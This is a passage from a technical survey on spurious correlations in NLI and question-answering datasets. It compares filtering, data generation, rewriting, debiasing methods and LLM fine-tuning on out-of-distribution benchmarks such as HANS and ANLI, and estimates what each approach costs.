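Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third.

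Suppose a word occurs in 900 examples and 40% of them are contradictions. Then z = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 900) ≈ 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the word occurs in only 90 examples, the same 40% gives a z of about 1.3, which chance could easily produce. Pointwise mutual information, the measure Gururangan and colleagues used, would be the same in both cases.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, a z of about 5. The word in the example would pass it with 1,300 occurrences but not with 900. This is why larger datasets show more artefacts even when the writers' habits stay the same. More data from the same writers makes a bias easier to detect without weakening it, and gives a model more evidence from which to learn it.

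The test picks out many common words with only a slight preference for one label, such as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. To see whether models learn such preferences, the researchers tested an ALBERT model trained on SNLI on single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. A single word is an unnatural input, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

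### Generating examples and filtering them

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues used this statistic to decide which machine-written examples to keep. (They are not the group that modelled four biases in question answering.) They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator, on SNLI or MNLI to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis to fit. They then checked the labels with a RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset, keeping only the pairs for which it gave the intended label a probability above 0.95.

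The next step, z-filtering, builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, the program computes z for every word, every pair of adjacent words and several other features, such as the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. It then lists the 20 most biased features for each label and rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its label. If "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, the program rejects further contradictions containing "nobody" but still accepts entailments containing it.

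GPT-2 had learned SNLI's biases so well that z-filtering would have removed about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the words and other features that led to rejection. Of the 5 million pairs this version generated for SNLI, about 2 million passed the label check, and about 800,000 of those would also pass z-filtering on their own.

They added the filtered pairs to the original dataset, both with and without z-filtering it first. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. The last row uses the z-filtered original dataset for SNLI and the unfiltered one for MNLI, because these did best on development data.

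| Training data | Training method | SNLI | SNLI hard | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original | Product of experts | 90.3 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
| Original and generated | Ordinary | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original and generated | Ordinary | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |
| Best of the two, with generated data | Product of experts | 87.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 68.8 |

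Changing the data helped about as much as changing the training, and doing both helped more, so a group does not have to choose between them. On SNLI hard, product of experts raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the original data and by another 1.7 with the new data. But the product-of-experts results come from single runs, with settings chosen separately for each test set. The HANS scores had standard deviations of up to 5.9 points, and the 54.4% for ordinary BERT is below the roughly 62% that other groups report.

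Judging by the published scores, the combined method lowered accuracy on SNLI's easy examples from about 95% to 89%. There was no such loss overall on MNLI, because the researchers kept all of its original data.

Z-filtering alone left 127,000 SNLI pairs and barely changed accuracy on SNLI hard, which was 80.5%. The filtered and generated dataset reached 82.4% even when cut to SNLI's original size, so most of the improvement did not come from having more data. Generation helped because it replaced the pairs that the filter removed.

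Training on the filtered and generated MNLI also improved BERT's results on the tests that Liu and colleagues had used to show how debiasing against one bias can make another worse. Its average across seven groups of these tests rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. None of the seven scores fell, though the one for stress tests rose by only 0.1 points. Filtering on many features at once seems to reduce the risk of moving a model from one known shortcut to another.

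The gains were smaller for stronger models. The generated data raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS, but by only 0.3 points on the hard part of MNLI's matched set.

### Rewriting the examples that carry the bias

A program can also edit biased examples. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, did this with an existing language model that fills in missing words, so they didn't need to train a generator. Where a word was too common under a label, they masked it along with some of its neighbours and had the model fill the gaps. For example, the contradictory pair "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps" became "He is awake" and "He sleeps", which is still a contradiction but no longer contains "nobody". Where a word was too rare under a label, they kept it and changed the words around it to produce more examples.

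To keep the label correct, they placed "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences as a hint. They then generated several versions, used a BERT model trained on the original data to estimate the probability of each version's label, and kept the version with the highest probability.

Ordinary BERT scored 63.3% on HANS. Training it on the edited MNLI raised the score to 69.0%, and adding product of experts raised it further to 72.9%. Wu and colleagues reached similar final scores, but their gain was larger because their baseline was nine points lower. Editing worked less well on QQP, the duplicate-question dataset. It raised accuracy on PAWS from 35.8% to 42.3%, far below the 56.5% reported for product of experts.

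Guo and colleagues also tested the MNLI model on seven datasets not built to expose a shortcut. Accuracy rose on six and fell on one, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Nearly half of the total gain came from RTE. The average gain is similar to what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues achieved by debiasing BERT on SNLI, although they tuned their method on each target dataset.

More recent language models can follow instructions about what to edit. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) began by finding the word pairs in SNLI's hypotheses that best predicted each label, such as "nobody is" for contradiction. GPT-5 mini then changed the premises of examples containing these pairs as little as possible, so that the unchanged hypothesis needed a different label. In one case, it moved two boys jumping on a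 trampoline indoors, which turned "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Two language models both had to approve each result.

The researcher then trained the classifier ELECTRA-small on 14,631 originals, their 14,631 rewritten partners and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass over the data. The share of test pairs on which it labelled both the original and rewritten versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on SNLI fell by one point, to 88.4%. When the ordinary pairs were left out of training, it fell to 84.1%.

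This is weak evidence of better generalisation, because the same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, and there was no independent test such as HANS. The procedure also leaves a cue in the rewritten data because it never produces neutral examples. The phrase "nobody is" no longer distinguishes contradiction from entailment, but it still rules out neutral, as would any recognisable trace of machine writing in a premise.

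### What generation costs, and what can go wrong

Generating additional data is much cheaper than paying people to write it. Wu and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to train the generator and 35 hours to produce the examples for each dataset. Even at $5 an hour, that comes to about $300, compared with at least $130,000 to have people write a dataset the size of MNLI. But both the generator and the model that checked its labels learned from hundreds of thousands of human-written pairs. For a task without such a dataset, a group would have to pay for one first or use a model that can already do the task.

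Wrong labels are the most serious error. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT on 549,000 generated pairs without the label check, it scored 75.4% on SNLI, compared with 88.6% with it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the check lowered accuracy on HANS to 57.0%, six points below ordinary BERT, so editing a dataset carelessly can be worse than leaving it alone.

A label check can introduce its own bias. The checking models had learned from the original datasets, so they are probably less confident about examples where the old shortcuts mislead. The new dataset needs those examples most. In the study by Román Jaimes, one of the two judges was the same model that had rewritten the premises. The judges were also told to assume that anything a premise does not mention is absent from the scene, which turns some pairs that other annotators would call neutral into contradictions.

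Generated text also contains nonsense. One pair in the filtered SNLI data, labelled "contradiction", has the premise "Hair stylist performing a haircut" and the hypothesis "A hailer is performing surgery". Such a pair may do little harm in training but would be unsuitable for a test set.

People can catch these errors for less than it costs to have them write examples. *WANLI* (2022) describes an NLI dataset for which workers revised and judged machine-written examples, and concludes that this is a better use of human skill at scale than asking people to write freely. At the 5 cents per label that an earlier labelling project paid, checking each of 433,000 pairs twice would cost about $43,000, a third or less of the estimated cost of writing them. Revisions and rejected pairs would add to the cost of checking.

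Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied the effect of training on unfiltered generated data. They expected a model's shortcuts to become stronger when it learned from text that a similar model had written. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to generate MNLI-style pairs and other copies to label them. The labelling models first trained on different amounts of MNLI's training set, from none to all of it. Each then trained on up to 73,000 further pairs, either generated or original.

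Only the model that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs clearly showed the expected pattern of accuracy rising on MNLI and falling on HANS. Generated data neither consistently strengthened the overlap shortcut nor removed it, and in most settings original MNLI data led to higher accuracy on HANS. The generator had copied MNLI's bias as well as the task. Hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise were more than twice as common in the generated data as in MNLI, but the share labelled entailment was nearly the same, at 92% compared with 90%.

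As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, and accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap misleads fell towards zero. The selection of generated examples can therefore matter more than the fact that a machine wrote them.

### Can a dataset be balanced?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They use the term *competency problems* for tasks in which no single feature should reveal the label. For example, film reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, but a reader who knows English would not decide on that word alone, since it could be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately benefits from using "amazing", but they are concerned with building and testing systems that understand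 how words combine.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend this reasoning to show where it leads. Their first example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets the standard for single words. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If correlations between single words and labels are spurious, those between labels and word pairs or longer phrases must be too.

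Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes every spurious correlation but keeps enough information to learn the task, and whether an algorithm could find it.

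They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. Most text leaves much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. A person asked who the president of the United States is will name the current one unless the context points to another year or a television series. Readers also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, though this is not always true. A model that had unlearned such defaults would make fewer mistakes in unusual cases but understand ordinary language less well.

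The argument rules out a dataset with no spurious correlations, but not one with fewer. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can remove some correlations and improve generalisation, as Wu and colleagues found when they limited the filter to chosen features. The two papers also serve different purposes. A test of whether a model understands negation should not reward it for relying on "amazing", whereas a model in everyday use may need to fall back on that word when it has no better evidence.

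Instead of more balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend

- training data with more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when a default fails;
- models that can decline to answer or ask a question when the context is insufficient;
- learning from a few examples instead of fine-tuning on a large dataset, with the effort of data collection going into larger test sets.

The paper illustrates its second proposal with the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. The paper does not test whether any of its three proposals reduces reliance on shortcuts. It notes that models may pick up spurious correlations from a few examples or from pretraining, and it makes an exception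 for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm.

### Making the bias stronger on purpose

If filtering a dataset always leaves some bias, it may only make that bias harder to see. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, therefore propose the opposite approach of training models on a dataset's biased examples and testing them on the rest. They aim to find out which training methods can cope with biased data, not to recommend collecting it.

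One method groups examples that a trained RoBERTa model represents similarly. An example counts as biased if it has the most common label in its group, and as anti-biased otherwise. This puts 79% of MNLI's training set in the biased part. RoBERTa-large scored 71.9% on the anti-biased test examples after training on all of MNLI, and the same after training on a random 79%. After training on the biased part alone, it scored 50.5%, although its accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed near 88%. Accuracy on the anti-biased examples also fell for two datasets whose creators had tried to limit bias, from 44.3% to 12.3% on ANLI and from 60.2% to 25.8% on WANLI.

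Neither of the usual remedies helped much. Utama and colleagues' method, which reweights examples using a briefly trained weak model, gave 50.7% on MNLI's anti-biased examples, and a filter that keeps the examples on which a model is least consistent gave 51.4%. Both methods had almost no counterexamples left to use, as in He and colleagues' test with a cue that always predicted the correct label.

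Putting anti-biased examples back into the training data was more effective. Restoring 20% of them recovered about half of RoBERTa's lost accuracy, but even restoring 70% did not recover all of it. In MNLI, that 20% is about 16,000 pairs. If someone could tell people what to write, they could write that many for roughly $5,000 to $6,600 at the rates Vania and colleagues paid.

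## Debiasing, filtering and extra data on the same tests

Most experiments on debiasing, filtering and new data compare one approach with ordinary training, and each uses its own models and tests. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) instead compares ordinary training on one dataset with four alternatives: adding existing datasets, augmenting the text automatically, debiasing and filtering.

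### Natural language inference

The NLI models are all versions of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, and the added dataset is MNLI. For augmentation, the researchers doubled the training set with EDA, which replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. For debiasing, they used the learned-mixin with penalty, in which the main model learns how much weight to give a bias-only model. For filtering, they used AFLite, which deletes the examples that are easy for simple classifiers, and they report keeping a tenth of SNLI.

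The OOD tests are ten groups of examples. Four come from the GLUE diagnostic set, three are stress tests made by altering MNLI examples, and three contain the HANS examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Ordinary | MNLI added | Augmentation | Debiasing | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
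| SNLI (in-distribution) | 89.6 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 62.6 |
| Diagnostic: knowledge | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| Diagnostic: word meaning | 65.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Diagnostic: logic | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| Diagnostic: sentence structure | 72.6 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 68.9 |
| Stress: antonyms and numbers | 77.9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Stress: distracting text | 73.5 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
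| Stress: spelling errors | 79.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| HANS: word overlap | 88.4 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| HANS: unbroken stretch | 28.2 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 46.3 |
| HANS: grammatical unit | 21.7 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Average of the ten OOD groups | 61.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Average without HANS | 68.4 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| Average of HANS alone | 46.1 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 59.6 |

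Nearly all the differences between the methods come from HANS. Filtering has the highest average across all ten groups, four points above ordinary training, but on the seven groups outside HANS, all five methods average between 68.4% and 68.7%. That 0.3-point difference is too small to rank them, because scores on those seven groups had standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.9 points when Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI five times.

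The HANS gains are also hard to attribute to debiasing itself. Random word edits (EDA), which use no information about any bias, raised the HANS average by 4.6 points, nearly as much as the learned-mixin's 5.1. As with AFLite's earlier gains on HANS, the models may simply have predicted entailment less often.

Adding MNLI did not raise the average on the stress tests, which is surprising because they are altered MNLI examples. This is one of several reasons to treat the table with caution. Of the 20 OOD scores for ordinary training and filtering, 19 are identical to those Le Bras and colleagues published two years earlier. Separate training runs would not agree so closely, so Gokhale and colleagues probably reused the earlier scores. If so, the filtering scores come from a training set of 182,000 pairs, a third of SNLI rather than a tenth, and the table combines results from two groups.

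The in-distribution scores look doubtful too. The 62.6% for filtering matches the accuracy that Le Bras and colleagues measured on a filtered version of SNLI, which is harder than the original. Gokhale and colleagues also tested their models on SNLI examples with small edits made by the CheckList toolkit. The edits barely affected the ordinary model, which scored 89.4%. The filtered model scored 72.3% on the edited text and the debiased model 89.2%, both well above their scores on unedited SNLI in the table. The table therefore probably overstates how much filtering and debiasing lower in-distribution accuracy.

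### Question answering

For question answering, the researchers trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six other datasets. The added data came from five existing datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA. They applied EDA to the questions. For debiasing, they used the method by Wu and colleagues that models four biases at once, so the debiasing result is not evidence about the learned-mixin.

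AFLite works only for classification, so they adapted it to question answering. They split the training set into ten parts, trained a model on nine of them to predict answers from the passages without the questions, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this for every part and kept the 10% of examples with the lowest F1. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Test dataset | Ordinary | Five datasets added | Augmentation | Debiasing | Filtering |
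|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in-distribution) | 63.8 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 49.6 |
| DROP | 20.1 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| RACE | 19.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 11.7 |
| BioASQ | 33.9 | 45.0 | 32.3 | 34.6 | 20.9 |
| TextbookQA | 28.6 | 40.5 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 19.6 |
| RelationExtraction | 62.8 | 72.9 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 45.3 |
| DuoRC | 32.7 | 43.4 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 21.5 |
| Average of the six OOD datasets | 32.9 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 34.3 | 21.4 |

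Unlike the NLI average, this one doesn't depend on a single test. The added datasets raised accuracy on all six tests by 7 to 12 points, while filtering lowered it on all six. Debiasing helped on every test, but only TextbookQA and DuoRC gained more than a point.

Wu and colleagues had found nearly the same pattern on the same six test sets. Training on five datasets instead of Natural Questions alone raised the average score from 34.0% to 44.1%, and debiasing then added only one point. The choice of training set also mattered when they used just one. BERT averaged 25.9% after training on TriviaQA, eight points less than after training on Natural Questions.

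Extra data probably helped more here than in NLI because it was more varied. MNLI's writers followed the same procedure as SNLI's and left similar cues, whereas the five question-answering datasets have different kinds of questions and texts. But the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, since no model was trained on an equal number of additional Natural Questions examples.

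Simple augmentation, which adds quantity without much variety, did not help. Gokhale and colleagues note that Longpre and colleagues also found that back-translation, which rewrites a text by translating it into another language and back, had no significant effect on OOD performance in question answering.

Filtering did poorly partly because it removed so much data. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model given only the passage answered 38.5% of Natural Questions correctly, so a filter that discards 90% of the dataset must also discard many questions that this shortcut doesn't solve. Training on a random tenth of the data would have shown how much of the loss came from having less data, but the researchers made that comparison only for handwritten digits. In that test, models trained on random samples generalised better than models trained on filtered sets of the same size.

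### Small edits to the text

Gokhale and colleagues also measured adversarial robustness, which here means accuracy after small changes to the test examples, such as swapped letters or synonyms. Averaged over six kinds of change, accuracy on SNLI was 79.7% with ordinary training, 80.0% to 80.1% with added data, augmentation or debiasing, and 64.3% with filtering. The corresponding figures on Natural Questions were 59.5%, 60.5% to 61.0%, and 47.4%.

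They conclude that filtering significantly harms robustness. Yet the filtered question-answering model was already much less accurate on unedited questions. The edits lowered its score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the ordinary model, so filtering made the model worse at the task rather than more sensitive to edits.

### What the comparison leaves out

MNLI and the five question-answering datasets already existed, so adding them cost almost nothing. Based on published pay rates, a group that had to commission MNLI would pay an estimated $130,000 to $173,000 for the writing. This would add 1.6 points on the ten NLI tests, a gain that debiasing matched. For question answering, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, estimate that a typical new question costs 60 cents to write. At that rate, SQuAD's 107,785 questions would cost about $65,000, and SQuAD is only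 one of the five added datasets. A gain of ten points might justify that cost. Where varied datasets already exist, a group should try combining them first.

Each approach also has only one method per task, and the methods differ between tasks. On handwritten digits, debiasing scored 68.7% on OOD images, compared with 47.4% for an added dataset. But the debiasing method there passed each image through random filters that change its colours and textures, which has little in common with using a bias-only model for text.

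### A comparison at equal cost

A fair comparison would give every approach the same budget. Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021), in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, did this for a different choice, between labelling text from a new field and pretraining a model on unlabelled text from that field. They paid annotators $13 an hour, measured the price of both options and looked for the best mix under the constraint

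X_a · C_a + X_p · C_p ≤ B

where X_a is the number of labelled items, X_p the hours of pretraining, C_a and C_p their prices and B the budget.

In one experiment on finding the names of chemicals, equipment and other entities in chemical patents, the budget determined whether it was better to spend everything on labelling or to spend some of it on pretraining. With $700, labelling 1,166 sentences gave an F1 of 93.3, while spending $620 on pretraining left enough to label only 133 sentences and gave 91.1. With $1,500, pretraining plus 1,466 labelled sentences gave 94.7, compared with 94.1 for 2,500 labelled sentences and no pretraining. A comparison between debiasing and new data should also cover several budgets.

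Bai and colleagues treat the engineer's salary as a fixed cost. For debiasing, this would hide much of the expense, because somebody has to find the bias and build a model of it. A suitable constraint would be

c · (n_train + n_tune) + g · R + w · h ≤ B

where c is the price of a labelled example, n_train the number of new training examples, n_tune the number used to choose settings, g the price of a training run, R the number of runs, w an hourly wage and h the hours spent studying the bias.

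Suppose two groups each have $2,000, and an NLI pair costs 40 cents. The first group spends everything on 5,000 new training pairs. The second pays an expert $800 for 20 hours of analysis, spends $200 on 500 pairs for tuning and $100 on computing, and uses the remaining $900 to buy 2,250 new training pairs. The experiment would test whether debiasing with 2,250 extra pairs beats ordinary training with 5,000. These amounts are only illustrative, but they show that debiasing costs money and that one budget can cover both debiasing and new data.

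The comparison would also need a random sample the same size as each filtered dataset, several methods for each approach and repeated training runs. It should not use the final test sets to choose settings, and it should report the HANS score separately rather than averaging it with others. It should also vary the share of counterexamples in the original data, since Reif and Schwartz found that neither debiasing nor filtering helped much when almost none were left.

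Filtering old data can make new data more useful. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either full or filtered SNLI, then fine-tuned it on each round of ANLI. Using filtered SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third.

The benefit of a debiasing method can be expressed as the number of extra training examples that would improve accuracy by the same amount. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports the scores needed to estimate this for a toy task, recognising digits whose colour is a misleading cue. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69.0% on OOD images and the best debiasing method reached 74.5%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 91.5%, so the advantage of debiasing shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5. Linear interpolation between the two ordinary training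 scores suggests that debiasing at 500 images was equivalent to adding about 390 images. The true figure is probably lower, because accuracy usually rises fastest at first.

### The nearest attempts

No study found so far compares debiasing with newly collected data at equal cost, but several come close. Khashabi and colleagues compared two ways of buying yes/no questions. Workers either wrote new questions for an estimated 60 cents each or made small edits to existing ones for 20 cents, usually to reverse the answer. If a new question costs one unit, an edit costs r units and each group contains one original and c − 1 edits, then C groups cost

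b = (1 + (c − 1) · r) · C

If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a budget of 1,500 units buys 3,000 questions in groups of four, instead of 1,500 separate questions. For the same money, training on the groups was about 10% more effective on questions edited by experts and 5% more effective on another dataset, though the test sets had only 339 and 260 questions. The advantage held as long as an edit cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question.

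The revised SNLI pairs did not meet that condition. They cost about twice as much as new pairs, but in tests by Huang and colleagues, training on them worked only as well as training on the same amount of ordinary data. At equal cost, they would probably have done worse.

Machine-written data changes the prices much more. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) estimates that an example for training models to follow instructions costs 50 cents or more if a person writes it and 1 or 2 cents if a model generates it. On one test, training on generated data gave worse results than training on the same number of human-written examples, but better results than spending the same money on human-written ones.

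Other studies fix the amount of data instead of its price. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a program that chooses which kinds of model error to collect for NLI, given a fixed number of adversarial examples. The paper compares this program with other ways to select or generate data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) give every model 10,000 training examples. They estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples costs about $5, compared with $55 to $550 for the larger sets from earlier augmentation studies. These estimates exclude the annotators' pay.

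Mikula and colleagues compared debiased models with models trained on other question-answering datasets, but did not count costs. Of the models trained on other datasets, only the AdversarialQA model relied less than the original model on every shortcut for which the original model's gap exceeded the human gap. The debiasing methods did not consistently reduce reliance even on the shortcuts they targeted.

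In November 2026, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Active Learning of Robust Models* that researchers had still studied efficient labelling and robustness to changed data only separately. Active learning saves money by labelling only the examples on which a model is unsure. But the paper shows that a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong about the counterexamples, so active learning skips the examples the model most needs to learn from. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead select whole sources, such as photographs from one region, on which the model is unsure on average. In classification tasks such as telling water birds from land birds, this improved accuracy on the groups where the models did worst.

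## Large language models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples

Most of the debiasing experiments described so far used encoder models of the BERT family, which output a label instead of generating text. Researchers can download these models and retrain them with any loss. But many large language models are available only through a company's interface. A customer can pay to fine-tune one on their own examples but can't switch the loss to product of experts, so they can change only the data. Stacey and colleagues therefore asked which 10,000 examples to upload so that the model also does well on unfamiliar text.

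GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R were fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on eleven other NLI sets. Six of these count as hard because fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them: the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, COPA-NLI and part of INLI. COPA-NLI tests whether a model can judge which of two causes or effects is more likely. The hard part of INLI contains hypotheses that a premise implies without stating them. The five easier sets are the two MNLI sets, FEVER, SciTail and the rest of INLI.

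### Encoders and language models compared

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Scores for the language models are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Six hard sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
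| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

With less than 2% of the training data, the language models matched the encoders on SNLI and beat them by at least 11 points on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research.

The hard average exaggerates the difference somewhat, because half of that average comes from ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Without ANLI, Gemini's lead over DeBERTa-large shrinks from 17.5 points to 12.8, and GPT-4o-mini's from 11.2 to 6.5. On WANLI the models barely differ. DeBERTa-large scores 61.6%, and the three language models score between 60.6% and 62.6%.

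### Model size and pretraining

Model size had already mattered among encoders. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where a model that follows the overlap shortcuts scores 50%. They used both the standard Hugging Face training program and their own, which produced the MNLI scores below.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
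|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Among the BERT models, accuracy on HANS began to improve only with BERT-base, although MNLI accuracy was already rising across the smaller models. Size was not the only factor. RoBERTa-base did as well as BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, and ALBERT-base, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, reached 69.2% with only 11 million parameters.

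The two HANS columns cast doubt on many debiasing results. Ordinary BERT-base scored 15 points higher with one program than with the other, and the higher score, 69%, is about what product of experts and similar methods achieved in earlier experiments. Longer fine-tuning also raised HANS scores but barely changed the larger models' MNLI scores. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier research that traced this effect to the few MNLI examples that contradict the shortcut, because models learn these examples slowly. A debiasing method should therefore beat an ordinary model trained long enough to learn from them.

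Pretraining can matter as much as model size. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. On ANLI, the 70-billion-parameter model overtook a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, but a released Llama model of the same size, with much more pretraining, did better.

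### What fine-tuning takes away

The language models were less accurate on the hard sets after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. The table shows their accuracy before and after.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
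| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| **Average, hard sets** | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, the rest | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
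| **Average, easier sets** | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |

Both models improved on MNLI, which shares many of SNLI's cues. On the hard sets, eleven of the twelve scores fell.

Some of this loss may come from models learning a stricter definition of entailment, rather than from shortcuts. Gemini's largest loss, 26 points, was on implied hypotheses. In one example, whispers follow a woman down the street as she drops litter on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property. INLI labels this entailment. SNLI's writers had to produce captions that were "definitely" true for that label, so a model trained on SNLI may learn to call such a hypothesis neutral.

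Most of GPT-4o-mini's drop in accuracy on the hard sets came within the first 5,000 training pairs. It averaged 59.7% after 5,000 pairs and 59.6% after 20,000, although its accuracy on SciTail kept falling, from 76.5% to 69.7%.

The comparison also changes two things at once. Before fine-tuning, the models saw three worked examples in the prompt and reasoned in steps before answering. Afterwards they gave only a label, so some of the loss may come from no longer reasoning in steps.

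A smaller experiment on mathematics supports this suspicion. After fine-tuning on 10,000 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini's average score on seven sets of problems from other sources rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Before fine-tuning, the model solved only 22.7% of MATH500, one of these sets, so it probably answered without step-by-step reasoning too. If so, fine-tuning did not lower the average score when both versions answered directly. The same comparison is missing for NLI, because the original model was not tested answering with a label alone.

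### Examples in the prompt or in the training data

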